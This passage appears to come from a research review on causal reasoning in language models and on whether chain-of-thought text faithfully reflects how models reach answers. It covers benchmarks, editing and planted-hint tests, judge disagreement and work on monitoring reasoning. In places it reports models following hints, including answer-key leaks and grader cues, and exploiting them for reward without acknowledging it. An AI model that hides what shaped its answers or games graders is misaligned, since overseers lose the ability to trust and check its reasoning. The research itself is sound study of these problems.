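Mohsin and colleagues then trained models to prefer the highest-scoring chains. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 78.4% to 83.3% accuracy on this task. But the training also improved how well the model carried out each kind of reasoning, so the gain doesn't measure the value of choosing the right template. Sampling eight answers from the model without this training and selecting the best reached 83.9%, but used eight times as much computation per question.

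### Similar questions with opposite answers

To test whether causal steps make answers depend on causes, researchers need questions that a model will get wrong if it relies on association. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of such questions. For example, one question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and its partner asks whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar training question will be wrong.

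The pairs cover three structures. With a confounder, one event causes the other two, as the monsoon does. In a causal chain, the first event causes the second, which causes the third. With a collider, two separate events each cause the third. Half the pairs reverse the pattern so that a model doesn't learn that one form of question always has the answer no. For example, typing practice does increase typing speed during the city's budget week, and budget week causes neither.

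The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters in several ways. One version learned only the answers. Another learned to write an explicit causal step before each answer. For a third, which they call implicit causal reasoning, training began with the full step but gradually stopped scoring the model on its earliest tokens. If $x$ is the question, $s_k$ is token $k$ of the step $s$, and $y$ is the answer, the loss on one example at training time $t$ is

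$$-\sum_{k > r(t)} \log p(s_k \mid x, s_{<k}) \; - \; \log p(y \mid x, s),$$

where $r(t)$, the number of tokens left out, grows during training. The idea is that the model will come to do this part of the reasoning internally.

In another test, the researchers put the same irrelevant passage before every causal step in the training examples. The passage did not change the steps or the correct answers.

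| Training | Confounder | Causal chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Explicit steps | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Implicit causal reasoning | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |
| Explicit steps, with noise | 69.9% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Implicit causal reasoning, with noise | 76.9% | 69.2% | 76.8% |

After training on answers alone, the model did about as well as the untrained model, so it learned almost nothing from the question pairs. The pairs did not systematically mislead it either, since a model that always copied the answer from the paired question would have scored close to zero. Explicit steps helped greatly with confounders and colliders but added only five points on causal chains.

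The written step helped less than the scores suggest. For umbrellas and traffic jams, it states that there is "no directed causal path" from one to the other and that the monsoon accounts for the connection. The hard part is determining that umbrella sales do not cause jams, and the model has to do that before it writes the first word of the step. In the list of lock states, by contrast, each line makes the next one easier. The extra text probably helped the model learn during training which feature of the question matters.

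Noise lowered accuracy by 16 points on average after training on explicit steps and by 9 points after implicit training. Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained on explicit steps still rely heavily on the wording and that implicit training reduces this. But implicit training removes tokens from scoring starting with the earliest, which in this test were the irrelevant passage, so it was bound to have an advantage.

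It is also doubtful that the reasoning became internal. Under the loss above, the model still sees the full step before the answer, and the researchers say that the implicitly trained model also generates steps before it answers. They found that its activations at the end of the question were much closer to those of the model trained on explicit steps than to those of the answer-only model. We would expect this if both models are about to write similar steps.

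### Consistency across tasks and topics

In CausalFlip, models had to know the causal relations already. In other experiments, the prompt states the relations and the model only has to apply them. Dettki (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, gave more than 20 models a set of collider problems that psychologists had earlier given to students. In one problem, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The model reads that mobility and urbanization are both low, then rates from 0 to 100 how likely interest in religion is to be low.

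The problems do not say how strong each cause is, so there is no single correct number. Dettki instead checked whether one causal model could account for all of a model's ratings. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent, the probability of the effect $E$ is

$$P(E = 1 \mid C_1, C_2) = 1 - (1-b)(1-m_1C_1)(1-m_2C_2),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the strengths of the causes and $b$ is the chance that the effect occurs without either.

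This formula produces a pattern called explaining away. Suppose each cause is present half the time, each has strength 0.8, and $b$ is zero. When the effect occurs, the probability that the first cause was present is 69%. Learning that the second cause was also present lowers this probability to 55%, because the second cause already accounts for the effect. A reasoner who works by association may miss this drop, since both causes are positively associated with the effect.

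Dettki measured consistency by fitting the formula to a model's ratings on most of the tasks and using it to predict the ratings on a task left out. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the ratings more consistent. The formula fit less well when the prompt contained irrelevant text, and step-by-step reasoning reversed much of that loss. It also made ratings more like people's, mainly for smaller and older models. The correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's ratings and the students' rose from 0.34 to 0.85, while the best models were already at about 0.85 and gained little.

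Judgements were already consistent between subject areas, so written reasoning did not make them more consistent. No model's ratings differed significantly between economics, sociology and weather, and neither did the students'. The psychologists had chosen topics that the students knew little about, so this result may not hold for familiar topics, where a model has stronger expectations. Replacing the variables with random strings of letters, digits and symbols also made little difference.

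*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), a later study with the same kinds of tasks, found that written reasoning often made models less sensitive to changes in the prompt, though the effect depended strongly on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of judgements in all eight conditions, whether it answered directly or wrote out its reasoning.

Most models in Dettki's study treated causes more like fixed rules than people did. When the prompt contained irrelevant text, step-by-step reasoning made some of them even more rigid. Such judgements are consistent, but Dettki warns that they could fail in real situations where the outcome is uncertain.

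### Checking the steps against a simulator

None of these prompts stops a model from writing a false causal link. Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026), in *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, tried to prevent such links with a system called MechSim. It works with scientific simulators, which explicitly model the mechanism in question. One of their epidemic simulators moves people through the states susceptible, exposed, infectious, hospitalised, and recovered or dead, at rates set by its equations.

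MechSim uses several language model agents. One turns the simulator into a graph in which each arrow is a permitted change, such as from infectious to hospitalised, with its rate and assumptions. Another runs the simulator. A third explains the results using only paths in the graph. If it claims that closing schools reduces deaths, it has to trace the effect from contacts to infections to hospital cases to deaths without skipping a state.

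To find out what matters most, the system changes one parameter or assumption $\phi$ from $\phi_1$ to $\phi_2$ and runs the simulator again:

$$\text{Sensitivity}(\phi) = E[y \mid \phi = \phi_2] - E[y \mid \phi = \phi_1],$$

where $y$ is an outcome such as the number of deaths. This is an intervention of the kind in the umbrella example, carried out on the simulator. In one COVID-19 scenario, replacing permanent immunity with immunity that wanes after 180 days raised the peak of the epidemic by 22.3% and deaths by 15,240. A last agent compares every claim with the graph, the scientific literature and these reruns, and sends back explanations that fail.

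The researchers asked MechSim and three other methods to rank six to nine policies in each of three settings. They compared the rankings with the results of a separate, more detailed simulator. Graph of Thoughts, the closest of the three to free-form reasoning, has a model write separate thoughts and then merge them. Logic-LM turns summaries of the results into logical rules that a program checks, and Causal-Copilot tries to discover causal relations from the simulators' output. All four methods received the same simulation results. With Qwen3-235B as the language model, the following shares of their top three recommendations were among the policies that the detailed simulator favoured:

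| Method | COVID-19 | Supply chains | Measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of Thoughts | 80% | 85% | 33% |
| Causal-Copilot | 67% | 86% | 67% |
| Logic-LM | 70% | 87% | 72% |
| MechSim | 83% | 91% | 78% |

MechSim came first in all three settings, but its lead over free-form reasoning on COVID-19 was far smaller than the variation between scenarios. The lead was larger with DeepSeek V3.2, where MechSim scored 83% and free-form reasoning 67%. Results on measles were mixed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, Logic-LM did better than MechSim on the same measure.

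MechSim differs from the other methods in several ways, so these results do not isolate the effect of restricting the reasoning to known mechanisms. When Yang and colleagues removed that component from the COVID-19 experiments, ratings of the explanations fell by about half, compared with about 18% when they removed the literature search or the analysis of context. But language models gave those ratings, partly based on agreement with the mechanism graph. The researchers did not measure how these removals affected the quality of the decisions. They also did not test the model with simple step-by-step reasoning about the same results.

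Even so, MechSim illustrates the difference between asking for mechanistic text and checking it. Either Mohsin and colleagues' template or MechSim might lead a language model to write that closing schools reduces contacts and therefore infections. With the template alone, the language model could just as easily write something false in the same style. Checking the text requires a separate model of the mechanism to compare it against. In the lock story, a few lines of code could apply each event and compare the result with the state the language model wrote. For most everyday questions, nobody has such a model of the mechanism, and checking against a wrong simulator would let wrong steps through.

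Checks can also be too loose. Yang and colleagues present one COVID-19 explanation as representative of MechSim's output. According to this explanation, severe adult cases still build up at the usual rate after schools close, because the closure does not change the hospitalisation rate. But the number of people entering hospital is that rate multiplied by the number of infectious people, which the closure reduces. The simulator also has no age groups, so it cannot support a claim about adults. The claim may have passed the check because the graph contains an arrow from infectious to hospitalised. A stricter check would compute the number of hospital admissions with and without the closure.

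### Causal words learned by association

Some researchers doubt that language models can reason about causes. In the best-known version of this objection, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) called language models "causal parrots" that may talk about causality without being causal. On this view, a model can write "monsoons cause traffic jams" because people have written similar sentences, just as a parrot can repeat a true statement.

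Chang and Chang (2026) develop the argument further in *TRACE*. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, and "because" or "therefore" can be the most probable word whether or not an inference supports it. They argue that written reasoning has the same problem, because each step is another probable continuation. Sampling several chains and checking whether they agree does not solve it, since the chains all come from closely related distributions and may agree because they share a bias.

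Chang and Chang also find no explicit machinery in a language model for stating which variables affect which, or for checking whether the available data are enough to answer a question. A statistician who claims that a subsidy on umbrellas would not affect traffic can do both. They propose TRACE, a format for recording each claim, its type, the evidence for it and the results of any tests. An agent would have to write this record before it saved a memory or acted on a plan. Chang and Chang have not yet tested whether this improves decisions.

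The first part of the objection relies on too quick an inference from how a model learns to what it learns. Training text includes passive observations of which events occur together, but also reports of experiments, such as a trial in which doctors gave some patients a drug and others a placebo. Representing what the drug does helps a model predict the results section of such a report.

Dettki's results with random strings also count against the strongest version of the objection. The models handled problems with newly generated strings as variables about as well as the ordinary ones. They can't have learned from their training text that one such string causes another, so they must have used the relations in the prompt. Dettki notes that developers may have trained some models on nonsense variables, but even then a model would have to apply a general pattern to new names. The results are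 evidence that models can apply a causal structure they have just read, but weaker evidence about whether they can work out the structure of an unfamiliar situation.

Chang and Chang accept that interpretability researchers have found signs of planning ahead in the networks, and internal representations that resemble the state of a world. They therefore defend a narrower claim, that training neither requires a correct causal model nor confirms that one has formed, and that users cannot inspect whatever structure does emerge. This claim is much harder to dispute. It is a good reason to check causal text, but it does not imply that the text only imitates reasoning.

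### How people answer similar questions

The parrot comparison assumes that people do something better. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, the psychologists Studdiford and Lupyan tested this by giving 142 people and 46 language models short stories about everyday causes. In one, coffee is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. Participants have to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The coffee is not on the stove, so it should get colder. 79% of people got this right, but fewer than 1% did when the story was about stew instead of coffee.

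People averaged 71% across all the questions. A second group of 70 people were later shown some of the questions they had got wrong, and they tended to repeat their mistakes, so inattention does not fully explain the errors. Some justified their wrong answers. The wording may explain some of the errors, since a reader could reasonably assume that someone who turns on a stove near a stew means to heat it.

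Models and people made similar mistakes. Across types of question, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model, favoured the right answer. For instance, both did better when the person in the question stood south of a distant city than when they stood south of a painting, although turning around changes neither relation. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) had earlier found a similar overlap on collider problems, where people and some models treated two independent causes as if they tended to occur together.

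Studdiford and Lupyan studied how the models produced these answers by looking at attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within each layer. They ran a model on a sentence such as "The painting is North of Ali" and replaced one head's output with that head's output for a slightly different sentence. Some heads affected the answer mainly when the second sentence changed a relevant word ("North" to "South"), and others mainly when it changed an irrelevant one ("painting" to "mountain").

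The models therefore did represent abstract relations, contrary to the idea that they contain only associations between words. But switching off the heads sensitive to irrelevant content made the models' answers less like people's to a much greater degree than switching off the abstract heads, which had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching for everyday causal questions. The evidence is fairly direct for models but indirect for people, because two systems can make the same errors for different reasons, and researchers can't switch off parts of a participant's brain to check.

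The most accurate models in the study resembled people less. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that people, too, can reconsider a mistaken answer and see what is wrong with it. Written reasoning might let a model do something similar. A fair test would give one model the coffee and stew stories with and without written reasoning, and see whether the gap between the two kinds of story closes.

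## Tests of whether written reasoning is faithful

In the earlier example, the name of a folder biased a model towards the answer "unlocked", although it wrote out the three toggles correctly. An experimenter can test this chain of thought in two ways. One is to edit the chain of thought, for example by changing the state after the second toggle, and see whether the answer changes. The other is to rename the folder. If the answer changes, the folder's name influenced it, and the experimenter can check whether the chain of thought mentioned the folder.

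A chain can pass one test and fail the other. The model's answer may depend on the written states, so that editing them changes the answer, even if the chain never mentions the folder that led the model to write those states. The chain may also include the folder when the answer doesn't depend on the rest of the text.

### Editing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected 100 chains of thought for each question on eight multiple-choice tests, all from one model with 175 billion parameters. Most chains had three to six sentences. The researchers edited them in four ways:

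- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had a model reword the beginning and then write the rest again.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. After an inserted mistake changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%. That was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. The correct figure was still in the question, but the model used the wrong one from the altered chain.

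To measure how much the answers depended on the chain, Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of answers that stayed the same against the share of the chain that came before the cut or the mistake. The area above this curve is zero if the answers never change and grows as they depend on more of the chain.

| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Area, chain cut off | Area, mistake inserted |
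|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed more than 60% of the model's answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on ARC Easy, where the model was nearly always right without it. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so it must have made almost as many correct answers wrong as wrong answers correct.

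Filler dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference, so this model was not relying on extra tokens or on a code hidden in its phrasing. Larger models depended less on their written reasoning on most of the tests, probably because they are better able to answer questions without it.

Lanham and colleagues warn against reading too much into these tests. A model's answer might be fixed before it writes any reasoning, and the text could still give the real reasons. The answer might also depend on the text even though the text leaves out something important. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports treating early answers and unfaithful text as separate problems. Models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain, whereas unfaithful text was more likely when the initial belief was weak.

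### Necessity and sufficiency of single steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a finer version of the editing test to 16 recent models. They deleted one sentence at a time and asked for the answer again. They also showed the model each sentence alone. If a chain has $n$ steps and led to answer $y$, then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\#\{i : y_{-i} \neq y\}}{n}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i = y\}}{n},$$

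where $\#$ counts the steps that meet the condition, $y_{-i}$ is the answer without step $i$, and $y_i$ is the answer with step $i$ alone. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that are enough by themselves. Basu and Chakraborty combine them into one score, $\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$, and treat a high score as a sign of genuine reasoning.

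Suppose a model writes each line of the three-line chain for the lock ("unlocked", "locked", "unlocked") by applying one toggle to the line before, and always takes its answer from the last state in its context.

| Lines the model sees | Answer |
|---|---|
| Second and third | unlocked |
| First and third | unlocked |
| First and second | locked |
| First only | unlocked |
| Second only | locked |
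| Third only | unlocked |

Only one of the three deletions changes the answer, so necessity is 1/3. Two of the three lines are each enough on their own to produce the answer, so sufficiency is 2/3. The score is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.11, even though the model needed every line to write the next one. Deleting a line afterwards does not undo its effect on the lines that follow. Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem in their test with added mistakes by having the model rewrite everything after the edit.

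These are some of the results on GSM8K and on a test of whether a movie review is positive or negative:

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
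| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty sort such results into three modes. In "genuine reasoning", the chain improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In "scaffolding", the chain improves accuracy but no individual step matters, as with Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K. In "decoration", the chain doesn't improve accuracy and no individual step matters. They conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter.

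The low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a model may have several ways to reach an answer. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because when deleting a step breaks one, the other still gives the answer. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has $k$ independent routes, deleting a step breaks at most $1/k$ of them, so necessity is at most $1/k$. They say that GPT-5.4's 0.1% would then require an implausible thousand routes. But under their bound, a score of 0.1% means that the model has at most a thousand routes, so it could have far fewer.

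The highest scores look suspicious too. A review is either positive or negative, so even a guess would match the original answer about half the time. Yet o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time when it saw a single step. It may have almost always switched to the opposite verdict, but it seems more likely that many of its replies contained no usable answer, which the formula would count as a change. Unusable replies could also explain why Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on the same two-way question when it had to answer directly. A model that could not do the task should score about 50%, so the 0% score does not prove Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that Kimi-K2.5 cannot do the task without reasoning.

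The claim about reinforcement learning is partly circular. Grok-4's developer has not said how it trained the reasoning version, and Basu and Chakraborty used that version's behavior to place it in the group trained without reinforcement learning.

One of their smaller experiments is more convincing. Deleting a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time on made-up reviews with a single cue, and 35% of the time when the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story". The rate also rose for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 8% to 28%, and for GPT-OSS-120B, from 18% to 30%. How much a model depends on its written steps can therefore vary greatly from question to question.

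### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of the second kind. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin's team arranged the answer options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. The chains of thought contained detailed reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

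In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to short reasoning.

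Chen and colleagues also tried more reinforcement learning with rewards for correct outcomes, which made the chains somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their chains mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Young gave the models 498 exam questions, each once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the reasoning relied on the hint openly. As a check, Young also searched for telltale phrases, then passed the remaining cases to three other language models.

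| Hint in the prompt | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Sonnet) | Acknowledged (two-stage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt give it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

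Young left the sixth hint out of this comparison because it only moved the suggested answer to the first position. The Sonnet judge's scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a different way of judging the text.

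Some of the lowest rates may be too low, because answers sometimes change without a hint. Moving the options changed 186 answers to the suggested one. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row were also due to chance, and none of those chains mentioned a hint, the rate for the remaining 464 would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

The two kinds of test can rank the same model very differently. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest rate of acknowledging hints, at 84.9%, but Basu and Chakraborty found almost no necessary steps in its answers about reviews. Their explanation has another problem, because they class the model as general-purpose, whereas Young lists it as trained with reinforcement learning.

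Whether a reader sees any sign of the hint also depends on which text they read. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model chose the suggested answer. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its replies.

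Keyword searches are crude. The list for the grader hint includes "evaluation", which a model could easily use without referring to a grader. Long reasoning is also more likely to contain a keyword than a short reply is. But the search alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap matters for commercial models, whose developers withhold the raw reasoning.

### When a mention counts as an admission

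The table of hints shows how much the measured faithfulness rate depends on the judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and found overall rates of 74.4% with the phrase search alone, 82.6% with the two-stage method and 69.7% with Sonnet. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the two-stage method but seventh by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

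The gap was widest for the professor hint, where the two-stage method counted 883 chains as faithful that Sonnet did not, while Sonnet counted only two that the two-stage method did not. For example, a model may write that a professor suggested B, work through the options, and conclude that B fits best. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a judge may not if asked whether the text presents the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

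Young measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For the professor hint, the judges agreed on 56.5% of cases. But the two-stage method accepted 97.3% of chains and Sonnet 53.9%, so unrelated judgements would have agreed on about 53.7%. This gives a kappa of only 0.06.

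Published rates for DeepSeek-R1 vary just as widely. Chen and colleagues reported 39%, and Chua and Evans reported 59%. Young's two methods gave 74.8% and 94.8%. The first two studies also used different prompts, so not all of the variation comes from the judges. Comparisons within one study are safer. For example, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1's reasoning training, mentioned hints only 7% of the time.

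Young did not label the cases by hand, so the comparison does not show which judge is right. Agreement with human labels can also be misleading. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a language model as a judge, and it agreed with their labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the chains it flagged as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. Because most chains did not mention the hint, a judge could agree with most of the labels and still be bad at identifying the chains that did.

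### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

A user might never write anything like a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked ordinary yes-or-no questions comparing two things, then swapped the two. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and separately whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes.

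The model answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200. In a typical answer to the first, it reasoned correctly that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. In one answer to the second, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might convince a reader who saw it alone, but the model did not apply the same standard to both questions.

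The researchers built 4,834 such pairs about places, films, books and other things, and used a language model to filter out ambiguous ones. Each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 percentage points.
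- On the question it got wrong more often, the correct answer was the opposite of this lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, extended thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure is two pairs out of 4,834, from a version limited to 1,024 thinking tokens. The rate was slightly higher with a limit of 64,000. The version with the higher limit made up reasons to answer yes or no to some questions that the other had declined to answer because it lacked the information.

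Random variation cannot explain most of these contradictions. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions. The rates also barely changed when the models chose words more or less randomly.

It is less certain that the models started from the answer and worked backwards. The order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second, each answer could really have come from the reasoning written for it. The researchers counter that the errors consistently favoured one answer for each type of question, and that a classifier could partly predict the bias from the model's activations before the reasoning began. They call their evidence preliminary and describe what they measured as behavioural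 faithfulness. A model could be consistent across such pairs even if its written reasoning didn't reflect how it reached its answers.

The researchers also found that, in hard mathematics, models sometimes jumped to a correct answer through a plainly illogical step and presented the result as proved. When shown that step separately, the same model classified it as illogical.

### The dispute over explainability

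Results like these led Barez and colleagues to argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. They require a faithful explanation to meet four conditions. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing a step with its opposite would make a difference. The conclusion must depend on the steps. The explanation must be complete, naming all the critical causes, and sound, following proper standards of reasoning.

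For example, a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. The other steps are correct, but they are not why the model answered 32.

The fourth requirement, soundness, fits poorly with the rest, because a model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately has given a faithful account. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that soundness is not strictly required, though they also list it among conditions that are jointly necessary.

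The later version of *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) is mainly concerned with how people use chains of thought. GPT-4o classified excerpts from 1,000 research papers on the subject and found that 217 relied on the chain as an account of the model's internal computation, including 14 of 35 papers in medicine. The first version reported an overall count of 244. The paper recommends checking a chain by other means before treating it as an explanation, but says it is still useful for communication and monitoring.

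Zaman and Srivastava reply that leaving out a hint may make a chain incomplete without making it unfaithful. A network computes many things in parallel, and a short text has to leave most of them out. On their three small models, the planted-hint test classed at least 80% of chains as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one, 60% did, so some of these chains had affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

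Next, they asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They generated 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentions the hint. With $n$ chains that follow the hint, of which $c$ mention it, this is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The figure was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 chains when the hint came from a professor. The other two small models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped any of the three when the hint was in tags or visual marks.

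Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the chains were only incomplete. But the chance of at least one success always rises with more attempts unless success is impossible. If each chain mentions the hint 13% of the time, 16 independent chains will include at least one mention 89% of the time, but someone who reads a single chain will still find no mention 87% of the time. The curves for other hints are flat, as expected if each chain almost never mentions them. The unreliable judge is another problem, because one false alarm among 16 chains counts as a success.

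Their strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $p_h(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer, given prompt $x$ and chain $c$. Adding the hint turns these into $x_h$ and $c_h$. The average direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{NDE} = E[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)], \qquad \text{NIE} = E[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)].$$

The direct effect is how much the probability of the hinted answer changes when the prompt includes the hint but the chain stays the same. The indirect effect is how much it changes when the prompt stays the same but the chain is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. If the probability starts at 10%, and rises to 30% with the hint alone and to 50% with the new chain alone, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40.

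For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. This is good evidence against the idea that such chains only justify an answer the model has already settled on, but it does not show that they are good explanations. By arguing for the professor's choice without mentioning the professor, a chain can both push the model towards that choice and mislead a reader.

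The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful, and Barez and colleagues do not expect a chain to describe every internal computation. Both sides accept that tests with hints can overstate the problem. They still disagree about whether a chain can leave out the decisive cause and count as faithful. An explanation of why the model gave one answer rather than another should include any hint that changed the answer.

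A monitor may need less than a full explanation. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions the models could not otherwise answer. According to its *june august 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. This fits the limits on serial depth. A model can copy "the answer is C" in a single pass, but if a clue takes many steps to decode, some of the work probably has to appear in the text.

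On this view, tests with simple hints are a poor guide to whether a monitor would notice complicated misbehaviour. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* also accepts that chains do not always reflect how a model solved a problem, but argues against distrusting them in general. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only a model's actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. It found that the leading models of its time were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. METR's result does not show that a monitor would notice influences that need no written reasoning, such as a preference for a professor's opinion.

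### Training models to write more faithful reasoning

Asking a model for better explanations does little to increase the share of its steps that are necessary. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of necessary steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Training can do much more, at least for hints. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain if it helps a second language model, the simulator, predict what the first would have answered to a different prompt. In the main version, the original prompt $x_o$ contains a hint and the altered prompt $x_c$ does not. The simulator $g$ reads the original prompt, the reasoning $r_o$ and the answer $y_o$, and the chain counts as faithful if

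$$g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c,$$

where $y_c$ is the model's actual answer without the hint. If the simulator is wrong, the model rewrites its own chain to state the hint's influence. Training then makes the rewritten chain more likely and the original less likely. It does not teach the model to ignore hints.

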